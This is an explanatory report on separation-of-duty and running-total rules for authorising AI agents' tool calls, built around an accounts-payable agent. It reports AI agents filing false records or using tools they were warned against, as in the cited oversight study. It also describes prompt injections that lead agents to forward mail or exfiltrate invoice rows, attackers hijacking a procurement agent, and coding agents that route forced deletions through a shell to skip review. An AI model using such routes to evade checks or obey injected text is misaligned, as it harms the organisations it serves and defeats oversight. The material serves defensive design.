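# Separation-of-duty and cumulative-exposure rules for authorising actions by AI agents

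## Background: why checking one action at a time is not enough

Separation-of-duty rules and cumulative-exposure rules are two kinds of control on what a computer system lets its users do. A separation-of-duty rule requires at least a stated number of different parties to take part in a sensitive task, so that no single party can complete it alone. A cumulative-exposure rule allows an action only if it would keep a running total, such as the money paid out in a day, within a set limit. Both are relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, because organisations have begun to let these agents pay bills, delete files, publish documents and grant access.

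### Agents, tool calls, principals and gates

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program connects it to tools and carries out the requests it writes. An agent usually has a model, external tools and data sources, a memory and some way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

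A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside system. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on authorising these calls in advance, agents use them to transfer funds, query databases, run code, send messages and delegate work to other agents. When an agent transfers funds, the bank receives an ordinary instruction with valid credentials.

Those credentials belong to a principal, an identity that holds permissions and to which the system attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls a principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal does not always correspond to one person or program. A clerk may have an ordinary account and an administrator's account, and three agents may share one set of keys. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against sharing keys and recommends that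 developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

The gate is the component outside the model that receives each tool call before it takes effect. In per-action authorisation, the agent submits a call that names a tool and its arguments, such as a payment tool with an amount and a payee. The gate identifies the principal, finds the rule that covers that principal and tool, and checks the arguments against it. It then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until another party approves.

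The gate's position outside the model matters because text that a model reads can persuade it to take actions its user didn't request. *Before the Tool Call* observes that at present either the model itself, through its training, or improvised input checks in the application decide whether a call runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an email agent asked to summarise ten unread messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the thread to an attacker. Such an instruction, planted in material that an agent will read, is called a prompt injection. A gate with a rule against forwarding mail to unknown addresses stops the call even if the model follows the instruction.

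The same paper points out that a gate which denies every action scores perfectly against attacks but leaves the agent useless. The rules therefore have to allow ordinary actions, and several of these together can cause harm.

### The accounts-payable agent

Companies already divide the work of paying suppliers into steps that software can take. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents that extract data from invoices, validate it against purchase orders and contracts, propose payments and execute them. A simpler arrangement has one agent with four tools, which let it create a supplier, record an invoice, approve the invoice and pay it. An authorisation gate allows each payment of up to $500 and sends anything larger to a person.

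Suppose first that the agent creates a record for a supplier that does not exist, records a $450 invoice from it, approves the invoice and pays it, so the company has paid $450 for nothing. The gate checks each of the four calls separately and allows them all. The agent may create suppliers because the company often has new ones, recording and approving invoices is its job, and $450 is under the cap.

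Now suppose the agent makes twelve payments of $450. The gate allows each one because it is under $500, but together they total $5,400, nearly eleven times the threshold for involving a person. Dividing a large action into pieces that each fall below a limit is called splitting. It can happen unintentionally, as when an agent makes the same twelve payments because it never receives the bank's confirmation and keeps retrying.

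A cap on each payment limits the total only if the number of payments is also limited. If the cap were lowered to $100, the agent could still reach $5,400 in 54 payments, and many legitimate invoices would then need human approval.

In both cases, each decision by the gate depends only on the current call and standing permissions. The twelfth identical request is therefore treated like the first, and a request to approve an invoice is treated the same way whoever recorded the invoice. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, finds this gap in all the common schemes, whether they grant permission by role, by attribute or tool by tool, because none of them evaluates sequences of actions. It classes the resulting failures as failures of authorisation rather than of the model's alignment, since the permissions themselves allow the sequences that cause them. Better training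 may make an agent less likely to carry out such a sequence, but it does not change what the permissions allow.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an outside attacker exploits a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because every entry is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

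### One rule for each failure

To guard against false invoices, an organisation can require that whoever records an invoice does not approve it, and whoever approves it does not pay it. It can enforce this rule by never giving one party all the permissions, or by checking who has already handled the invoice. Either way, an agent that invents a supplier needs somebody else to approve its invoice.

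To guard against the twelve payments, a second rule forbids any payment that would take the day's total above a set limit, say $2,000. If *T* is the total already paid, *a* the amount of the new payment and *L* the limit, the gate allows the payment only when *T* + *a* ≤ *L*. Four payments of $450 bring the total to $1,800, and the gate refuses a fifth because it would bring the total to $2,250. The gate still checks each payment separately against the cap on single payments. *AGATE* (2026) describes a gate of this kind. Where an authorisation sets bounds on amounts, each call must fit within both the per-call limit and what remains of the cumulative limit.

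Neither rule can replace the other. With separation alone, the approver receives twelve unremarkable invoices for $450, perhaps over an afternoon and among two hundred others, and approves each one. $5,400 leaves the account even though different parties acted at every step. An alert approver might notice the pattern, but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the amounts. The running total limits how fast the company can lose money, but it doesn't check whether an invoice is real. With the running total alone, a single false invoice for $450 passes because it is well within the $2,000 limit. At four such invoices a day, the company loses $36,000 over twenty working days without ever exceeding its limit.

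Some harmful sequences escape both separation-of-duty and cumulative-exposure rules. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent told to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is innocuous. They call this a cumulative violation, a term that here covers more than running totals. A reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier events, whereas a local violation is visible in the call itself. A second party at the sending step helps only if that party can see where the file came from, and a limit on records disclosed helps only if the gate can detect that the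 file contains records.

### Where the rules come from

Separation of duty began in accounting and financial workflow, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). Banks and armed forces also used it, sometimes calling it "the two-man rule". In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace its first appearance in the computer security literature to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, which uses the name "separation of privilege". The tutorial credits Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock with one. Once different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. The argument covers honest mistakes as well as deception, so it also applies to an AI agent that misreads a document.

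In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney used the idea to explain how businesses control fraud and error. They argued that earlier work on computer security had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected the commercial interest in correct records. That October, 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants held a workshop to test the paper. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) edited the proceedings, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

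Clark and Wilson relied on two main mechanisms. Well-formed transactions keep the records consistent with one another, as double-entry bookkeeping does, and separation of duty keeps them consistent with the world. A computer usually has no sensors to check that a delivery arrived, so the business splits the operation into parts and has a different person perform each.

Their example, as Li and colleagues retell it, was a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice and comparing it with the order, verifying that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorising payment. A business may not need a separate person for every step. Li and colleagues suggest a looser policy that requires at least three people across the four steps and doesn't let the same person order the goods and authorise payment.

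The false invoice shows why the second mechanism is necessary. In the agent's books, the payment matches the approval, the approval matches the invoice, and the invoice matches a supplier on file. Only a party with independent information, such as the knowledge that nothing was delivered, can find the fault.

### What changes when the parties are agents

The most obvious difference between a clerk and an agent is speed. A clerk who splits a payment into twelve needs time to enter each part, and colleagues nearby might notice. An agent can issue the twelve calls in seconds, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. A weekly review of the accounts would reveal the $5,400 only after it had been paid out.

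Agents can also copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on how to tell one AI from another. The article cites a commercial model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If twelve sub-agents make one $450 payment each, and the gate keeps a separate total for each of them, no total passes $450. Whether the limit is effective therefore depends on whose actions the gate adds together.

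New identities are very easy to create, which undermines separation in a similar way. An agent with the right permissions can start a second agent much faster than a company can hire a second clerk, then send the new agent the invoice to approve. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that formal separation degenerates into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests.

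The last difference is that the threat of punishment may not deter agents. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, justify the rule partly by deterrence. One person who both creates and approves purchase orders can easily invent an order and pocket the money. Two people would have to conspire, which carries a much higher risk of being exposed and caught. Deterrence works only if the participants mind being caught. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a competent agent will refrain from harm if the sanction would set back its own goal. But the sanction has to fall on the agent that did the harm, which is hard when that agent may have ceased to exist months earlier.

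There is some experimental evidence, but most of it is thin. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of agents, all built on Grok models, that could steal, assault one another and set fire to buildings. Where strict rules refused such actions before they took effect, the rules blocked 341 attempts across 18 runs and no crimes occurred, though this is close to true by construction. Where the town punished proven crimes afterwards, the median gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But in the study that produced this figure, a single agent whose prompt had primed it to offend received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general. Among the other agents, more certain proof was associated with less crime.

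A broader test suggests that oversight has some effect. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, gave seven models tasks in which they could file a false record or use a tool that the prompt warned against. Telling the models that they were under evaluation tended to reduce both kinds of misconduct, though weakly. Opportunity had a more consistent effect. When the approved tool failed permanently rather than briefly, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. Needham's argument for two keys therefore carries over from clerks to agents better than the argument from fear of being caught. A second party in an agent's workflow is worth including only if it stops bad invoices, because we cannot rely on its presence alone to discourage them.

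## The forms a separation-of-duty rule can take

The false $450 invoice got through because one agent carried out all four steps. An organisation can forbid this in several ways, which differ in how much history the gate must store and how much useful work they block. Simon and Zurko sorted them into five forms and described each in terms of roles. A role is a named job with a set of permitted actions and a set of objects to act on. Suppose the company defines a clerk role (creating suppliers and recording invoices), an approver role and a payer role, and runs several agents that might hold them.

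### Simon and Zurko's five forms

Under static separation, no principal may ever hold two roles that the organisation has declared exclusive. The system checks this when an administrator assigns roles, so the gate needs the current list of permissions but no record of past actions. If clerk and approver are exclusive, an agent that records invoices can never approve one, even an invoice it has never handled. This is stricter than fraud prevention requires. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department in which an idle purchasing officer helps the clerks enter a backlog of invoices. This does no harm as long as somebody else verifies the ones the officer entered. Simon and Zurko consider static separation impractical because real organisations work this flexibly. The objection is weaker for agents, since a company with a backlog can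 start another recording agent instead of borrowing the approver.

Simple dynamic separation lets a principal hold both roles but not use them at the same time. The gate must therefore check which roles are active when the call arrives. An agent could still record the false invoice in the clerk role, drop that role, then take up the approver role and approve the invoice. Li and colleagues conclude that this rule doesn't enforce separation of duty, because one user can finish the whole task over several sessions. The rule is useful for limiting the permissions available at any one moment. The American standard for role-based access control nevertheless calls it "dynamic separation of duty", so a company that switches on that feature alone may wrongly believe that it has enforced separation of duty.

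Object-based separation, which Nash and Poland proposed, depends on the item rather than the role. A user may carry out a transaction on an item only if the user has permission for that type of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on the same item. The gate therefore needs a record of who has acted on each invoice. Agent A can record invoice 117 and approve invoice 118, which agent B recorded, but A cannot approve 117. In Simon and Zurko's wording, the rule forbids any second action on the same target, so an agent that mistypes an amount cannot correct it. The rule is also too loose in one respect, because a supplier record and an invoice are different objects. An agent that invented a supplier may still approve that supplier's invoice if another agent recorded it.

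Operational separation requires a list of all the actions in a business task, and no principal may hold roles that together cover the whole list. The check can take place when an administrator assigns roles, so the gate again needs no history. In the four-step payment task, an agent may hold the clerk and approver roles, but not the payer role too. This prevents an agent from recording one invoice, approving a second and paying a third, even though that is harmless. It still allows one agent to create the supplier, record the false invoice and approve it, which leaves the paying agent as the only safeguard.

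Simon and Zurko added history-based separation, which combines the list of actions with a record of who did what. A principal may hold permissions for every step but may not perform all the steps on the same target or collection of targets. Because the rule covers collections, it can link the supplier record to the invoice. Agent A may now correct its own typing error, and may record, approve and pay as long as it does so on different invoices. Read literally, the definition still allows one agent to perform three of the four steps on a single invoice. The company has to add the combinations it wants to forbid, such as recording and approving the same invoice.

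History-based rules can also govern the order of steps. Approval has to follow recording, but two approvals of the same invoice can come in either order. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that combined fixed and free ordering, which banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk entered the instruction, and then one officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team had to authorise it, in either order. Management activated one or two officers from each team every day to make collusion harder. Several thousand units were in use.

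### Recording who did what

Simon and Zurko describe the history as a three-dimensional matrix of principals, actions and targets. The entry *H*(*p*, *a*, *t*) is 1 if principal *p* has performed action *a* on target *t*, and 0 otherwise. When agent A asks to approve invoice 117, the gate looks up *H*(A, record, 117) and refuses if the entry is 1. To enforce the order of steps, it also checks that another principal has recorded the invoice. Ten agents, four actions and 50,000 invoices make two million entries, nearly all zero, so a real system would store only the entries equal to 1.

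A single bit records that an action happened, but not when, how often or for how much. If somebody raises the amount on an invoice after its approval, the approval entry is still 1. The matrix also has a row for each principal, and one person may have several principals. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the principals that belong to one user, so that the rule separates users and not just accounts. It is harder to decide which agents belong in one group.

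Nash and Poland keep the history on the item itself. Each invoice carries a label with a slot for every type of transaction. A slot contains the identifier of the user who performed that transaction, or a marker meaning "not yet executed" or "not permitted". The gate checks that the user may perform this type of transaction, that the invoice allows it, and that the user's identifier does not appear in any other slot. If a later change to the data, such as an altered amount, invalidates an earlier step, the system resets that slot to "not yet executed" and somebody has to repeat the step.

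Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, developed a similar mechanism called a transaction control expression. It starts as a list of the remaining steps and the role each requires, and becomes a history as people carry them out. His example is a voucher for a cheque, which a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk issues.

| At the start | After preparation | After approval | After issue |
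|---|---|---|---|
| prepare: clerk | prepare: Tom | prepare: Tom | prepare: Tom |
| approve: supervisor | approve: supervisor | approve: Dick | approve: Dick |
| issue: clerk | issue: clerk | issue: clerk | issue: Harry |

A different person must perform each step on a voucher. If Tom prepared the voucher and tries to issue the cheque after Dick has approved it, the system blocks him, even though he is a clerk and that step requires one. Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

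This works because a voucher passes through a few steps and then leaves the system. An account, however, stays open for years and may receive hundreds of debits and credits, more than the organisation has clerks. Sandhu notes that requiring a different person for each entry would paralyse the business. He therefore lets people change accounts only as a side effect of processing vouchers, and keeps the full history of each voucher but only a short history of each account, including who opened it. The short history also lets the system apply a rule across related objects. For example, the system can stop Dick from approving cheques drawn on an account he opened. Similarly, a gate that stores which agent created each supplier record can stop that agent from approving the supplier's invoices.

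Sandhu also considered programs that make the approval decision themselves. He wanted a separate program for each of the three steps, and a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. He disagreed with others who had argued that one program could perform every step as long as its programmer did not also use it in production. For agents, the same rule means that the company must also ensure that no one person can change the instructions and tools of all the agents. If one engineer can rewrite the recording, approving and paying agents, that engineer can produce a false payment without appearing in the history of any invoice.

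### The policy and the roles that implement it

Li and colleagues define the goal of static separation without mentioning roles. Take a task that needs *n* permissions, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and choose a minimum number of users *k*, where 1 < *k* ≤ *n*. The system is safe if no group of fewer than *k* users together holds all *n* permissions. In symbols, for every group *S* of *k* − 1 users,

⋃ perms(*u*) for *u* in *S* ⊉ {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}.

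With *k* = 2, no single user can complete the task. A larger *k* also protects against collusion. Li and colleagues' looser rule for Clark and Wilson's purchase combines two such policies, one with *k* = 3 for all four permissions and another with *k* = 2 for ordering and payment. In their example, Alice can verify deliveries and authorise payments, while a colleague can order goods and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so the *k* = 2 policy holds, but together they have all four permissions, which breaks the *k* = 3 policy.

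Making roles mutually exclusive is one way to enforce such a policy, but it can fail. Suppose the company makes clerk and approver exclusive, and an administrator later adds the approval permission to the clerk role to clear a backlog. No agent holds both roles, so the exclusion rule is still satisfied, yet every clerk agent can now record and approve the same invoice. Checking agents' permissions against the policy itself would reveal the problem. *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as a Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (Kuhn, 1997) examines the conditions under which exclusion provides safety. According to Li and colleagues' description of Kuhn's work, one safeguard is to forbid any other role from containing a permission that belongs to one of the exclusive roles.

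Li and colleagues proved that checking a separation-of-duty policy directly is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether users comply with exclusion rules is easy, since the system looks at one user at a time. But checking whether a set of exclusion rules enforces the policy is also coNP-complete, even when the rules only exclude pairs of roles and the policy only requires two users.

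In practice these results matter mainly for long tasks with many permissions. The running time of the direct check grows exponentially only with *k*. For a bank with 40,000 users, about the size of one that Li and colleagues cite, a program checking a two-person policy has to examine each user separately. For a four-person policy, it would have to examine more than ten trillion groups of three if it simply tried them all. For a short task such as a four-step payment, the program can avoid most of this work. Only the task's own permissions matter, and four permissions can form at most sixteen different sets, so the program can treat all users with the same set as one.

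The work needed for the second check, which tests the exclusion rules against the policy, depends on the number of roles, and the same bank had only about 1,300. Li and colleagues show how to translate this check into a standard logic problem that existing solvers usually answer quickly. The company has to repeat it only when a relevant permission or the role hierarchy changes, whereas the direct check has to run whenever a user gains a role. Exclusive roles are therefore better suited to a company that creates and retires agents all day but seldom redefines their jobs.

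### Bob pays his own order

Even a correct static policy only restricts which permissions a user holds at the same time, while the steps of a purchase happen at different times. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorise payments. Bob uses it to authorise payment for his own order, which is still open. Every check of the policy would have passed because he never held both permissions at once, even though he both ordered the goods and authorised the payment.

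Li and colleagues suggest two remedies. Before revoking a permission, the organisation can clear from the system every unfinished task that involves it. Or it can keep a history of those tasks and check it before Bob acts on them.

Bob's situation arises for a human employee when he changes jobs, but for an agent that receives its permissions task by task, it can arise with every invoice. Suppose a gate gives agent A permission to record invoice 117, withdraws it a few seconds later, and then gives A permission to pay whatever is due. Granting permissions so briefly is otherwise good practice, because it limits what a hijacked agent can misuse at any moment. But A never holds both permissions at once, so a static rule doesn't stop it from recording and paying the same invoice.

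Before the component that issues permissions lets A pay invoice 117, it must look up who recorded and approved that invoice. Clearing unfinished tasks instead would cancel each invoice as soon as the recording permission expired. Botha and Eloff combine the two controls in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*. Their system makes a permission available only while the user is performing the task, and uses the record of each purchase order to prevent whoever initiated the order from approving it.

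### When there are too few parties

A rule that excludes people from steps can leave nobody to perform the last one. The workflow satisfiability problem is the question of whether a process can finish under its rules. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, define a valid plan as one that assigns an authorised user to every step without breaking any constraint. A workflow is satisfiable if it has at least one valid plan. Without one, the security rule has the effect of a denial of service, as *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) puts it.

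Suppose a rule requires one agent to record an invoice, a second to approve it and a third to pay it. If only agents A and B are available, A can record the invoice and B can approve it, but neither may pay it. Changing the order of assignment doesn't help, because each step needs a different agent.

A third agent is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose A and B can record, A and C can approve, and only C can pay. The process can finish if B records, A approves and C pays. If A records the invoice instead, only C can approve it, and then no agent is left to pay. A gate that checks only the current call would let A record the invoice, because that step breaks no rule, and the process would get stuck later. To avoid this, the gate must check before each step whether eligible parties would be left for all the remaining steps.

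Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), designed a planner that works out possible assignments of people to tasks before the process starts and revises them if something goes wrong. Their example is a tax refund, in which a clerk prepares a cheque, two managers separately decide whether to approve it, a third manager collects the decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. An office with only two managers could complete the approvals and then find that nobody is allowed to collect them. The planner would detect this before anyone prepared the cheque.

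Wang and Li proved that satisfiability is NP-hard even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different users. This problem is equivalent to colouring a network so that linked points never share a colour, with steps as the points and users as the colours. As with the coNP-completeness results, the hard cases are unlike ordinary business, because they have many steps and few users, whereas a payment process has few steps. Three steps and forty agents give only 64,000 possible assignments. Constraints that depend on particular relationships, such as a ban on close relatives handling the same order, are harder in theory, but Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, use off-the-shelf solvers to handle constraints that depend on who the users are. The obstacle for a company with an accounts-payable agent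 is therefore likely to be a shortage of eligible parties rather than the computation.

With only A and B available, the simplest response is to hold the invoice until a third party returns, which keeps the rule intact but delays the payment. Nash and Poland warn that staff faced with such delays, for example when a colleague is at lunch, will break the rules by borrowing passwords. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes two ways for an administrator to end the deadlock. The administrator can cancel the process, which complies with the policy but leaves the supplier unpaid, or grant an extra permission so that the payment goes through, which violates the policy. If the company lets A both record and pay the invoice, B's approval becomes the only independent check against a false invoice, instead of one of two.

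A supervisor can sometimes fill in for a clerk. Sandhu allows this without special authorisation, provided the history then stops supervisors from approving their own vouchers. The arrangement takes up the supervisor's time and would be dangerous without the history check.

Sometimes enough people are present but the wrong one has already acted. Suppose a supervisor prepared a voucher and no other supervisor is free to approve it, but a clerk is now available. The office can void the voucher and start again, which takes the most work. Nash and Poland suggest that the clerk rerun the preparation under the clerk's own name, which frees the supervisor to approve. Sandhu adds the quicker option of changing only the name, but the clerk then takes responsibility for work they may never have examined. An agent can put its name to another's work without effort, so the substitution would satisfy the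 rule without adding a check. Rerunning the step is safer because the second agent at least has to process the invoice. None of these changes helps A and B, who still need a third party.

A company can permit an override for emergencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one in its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. People in designated roles can bypass access controls under conditions that the organisation has defined, and the system keeps an audit record. NIST has in mind situations such as a threat to human life or to a critical function. Misuse of an override can be caught only afterwards, by somebody reading the record, so a late invoice is a poor reason to allow one.

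The company can also prepare for absences. Wang and Li call a workflow resilient if it can still finish when up to a stated number of users are missing. If three steps must each be done by a different agent, and every agent is eligible for every step, the workflow needs four agents to survive the loss of one. The calculation is harder when users can drop out midway, whether or not they may return. Spare agents cost money, and each extra one with a payment permission is another that an attacker could exploit. If all four agents depend on the same model provider, a single outage removes them all, including the spare.

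### What NIST requires

Control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers separation of duty. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". NIST leaves the list of duties to each organisation. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* page lists AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a failure would do more serious damage.

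NIST's discussion of the control recommends dividing business and support functions among different individuals or roles, and having different people administer access control and audit. In the accounts-payable example, whoever can change the gate's rules should not be able to edit the ledger. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all of them together. An agent that creates suppliers in one application and pays them through another would pass a review of either application alone.

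AC-5 doesn't specify a minimum number of parties or whether rules should be static or history-based. A company could meet the control's wording by documenting that recording and approval need separation and giving the two jobs to different roles, yet still leave Bob's route open. The control also refers to "individuals", with no guidance on how to count agents.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists a general concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes AC-5. A company that follows this approach would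 therefore have to decide, before any guidance on agents is available, which of its agents' duties need separation.

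## Which agents and identities count as separate parties

Separation of duty has to apply "between users, not just principals", as Simon and Zurko put it, so two accounts held by the same person count as one party. A company can fairly easily group its employees' accounts by person, because it knows who holds each one. For agents, it first has to decide what would make two of them the same party.

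Suppose agent A records invoice 117 and agent B approves it. They may still not be separate parties. Ruth in accounts may run both, and could then get a false invoice paid by changing two sets of instructions. A may have started B and told it what to approve. The two may also share a credential, so the gate cannot distinguish their calls. If A can use B's key, it can approve its own invoice in B's name. Microsoft and the Australian Signals Directorate both advise against shared credentials. Microsoft also recommends giving every agent a stated purpose and a named human owner.

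How much these connections matter depends on what the company wants to prevent. If A misreads an invoice, B may well notice the mistake even though Ruth owns both. If a prompt injection takes over A, B can still serve as a check as long as it doesn't take instructions from A. But if Ruth is dishonest, her own agents won't stop her, however many she has.

### Measuring how many principals must act

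It is also easy to misjudge whether a second principal is necessary. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this and applies it to the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode. The method starts from a working system and finds the smallest groups of principals that can complete each action, whereas Li and colleagues started from a policy and asked whether a system's permissions satisfy it.

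The starting point is a portfolio, a fixed list of outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. An outcome is a finished result. In a payment system, the outcome would be the money reaching the account, while the request and the approval only contribute to it.

A set of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let them bring it about without anyone else's help. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that may need to compensate a client. If neither the case handler nor anyone else has access to payments, there is no sufficient coalition. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the two together are the only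 minimal sufficient coalition.

Coalitions can change while a system runs, because agents start and stop. For each configuration *C* and outcome *x*, Chen and colleagues therefore gather the minimal coalitions from every state that the configuration allows into a collection, *H*(*x*). The size of the smallest coalition in *H*(*x*) is *m*(*x*), the number of principals that the system actually requires. If an agent can act alone in even one of those states, *m*(*x*) is 1.

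They then calculate three measures. Let *N* be the number of outcomes in the portfolio and *R* the number that the configuration can bring about at all.

- System Authority is the share of the portfolio within the system's reach: *v* = *R* / *N*.
- Authority Separation is the average number of principals required, taken over the outcomes within reach: *m̄* = (1/*R*) Σ *m*(*x*).
- Principal Authority measures what one principal *p* can do: *a*(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), where *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest coalition in *H*(*x*) that includes *p*. An outcome that *p* cannot help to bring about adds nothing.

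A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, ½ if it needs one partner and ⅓ if it needs two. Only the smallest coalition that can achieve the outcome counts, so an agent with one unsupervised route scores 1 even if ten other routes would need a reviewer.

Codex's "Ask for approval" setting shows how the arithmetic works. The portfolio has 599 outcomes. The Assistant, which is the agent doing the work, can bring about 318 of them alone and another 279 together with the human user. The other two are out of reach. The Assistant's Principal Authority is therefore

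(318 × 1 + 279 × ½ + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764.

The user is necessary only for the 279 shared outcomes and scores 139.5 / 599 = 0.233. Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467, so the system requires about one and a half principals on average. The principals' scores need not add up to 1, because they measure what each principal can do, not how the principals divide a fixed amount of power.

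### What the three coding agents require

Chen and colleagues tested 13 configurations: three of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI. The 599 outcomes cover files, program execution, networks, identity and access, software delivery, data systems and applications. The team inspected the source code and ran experiments in simulated environments. They supplied each approval decision themselves, so the results show what the systems allow, not how often reviewers approve actions. The table gives the main figures.

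| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Authority Separation | Main agent's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
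| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's "Full Access" setting mainly removes the second party from the 279 outcomes that needed one, so the share that the Assistant can achieve alone rises from 53% to 100%. The setting adds only two outcomes to those Codex could already achieve.

In the "Approve for me" setting, the Guardian, a reviewer built on a language model, replaces the human user. The Assistant's score is unchanged, but the Guardian's is 0.457, nearly twice the user's. The difference comes from 134 outcomes that the Guardian can bring about alone. Unlike the bank's reviewer, which could only approve, the Guardian can also act, so an attacker who took it over would not need the Assistant for any of those 134 outcomes.

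OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor, but the agent can still run shell commands and delegate to other agents that edit files. Plan therefore allows the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build setting, and no outcome in either setting requires the user. Gemini's Plan setting also removes the shell, which cuts the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

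Gemini's other settings differ in how often the user has to confirm. Default requires confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Model Review adds a reviewer, also built on a language model, to whatever the setting already requires. It covers all outcomes except 11 that finish before the review.

A required approval adds a party only if every route to the outcome goes through it. Codex checks for commands that force deletion and either rejects them or sends them for review. Chen and colleagues found that the Assistant could open a permitted shell and pass the same command to it, and Codex did not check the command again. The Assistant could therefore delete files inside the workspace without a reviewer. A sandbox (a limit on what running programs can reach) still blocked it from deleting files outside the workspace, so those deletions still needed a second party.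 OpenCode had a similar gap but no sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without a second party. The team reported both problems privately in September 2026.

The accounts-payable system could have the same weakness. Suppose B records invoices, C approves them, and the payment tool requires both. If agent A can reach the bank directly with a key it found in a configuration file, the coalitions that can make a payment are {A} and {B, C}. B and C still need each other to make a payment, but A can send the company's money alone.

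These figures apply to particular versions of the products and to one list of outcomes, in which trivial and dangerous outcomes count equally. The figures for Authority Separation are best read as upper limits, because if Chen and colleagues missed a route, the real system can do at least as much as they found and may need fewer principals to do it.

### More agents, but not more checks

Adding an agent to a system can have two quite different effects. In what Chen and colleagues call authority replication, the new agent can do alone what the first could already do alone. In authority separation, the new agent becomes necessary, and the first can no longer act without it. The scores show the difference for a single outcome:

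| Design | Minimal coalitions | Scores | Principals required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | {A} | A: 1 | 1 |
| B can also act alone | {A}, {B} | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 |
| A needs reviewer R | {A, R} | A: ½, R: ½ | 2 |

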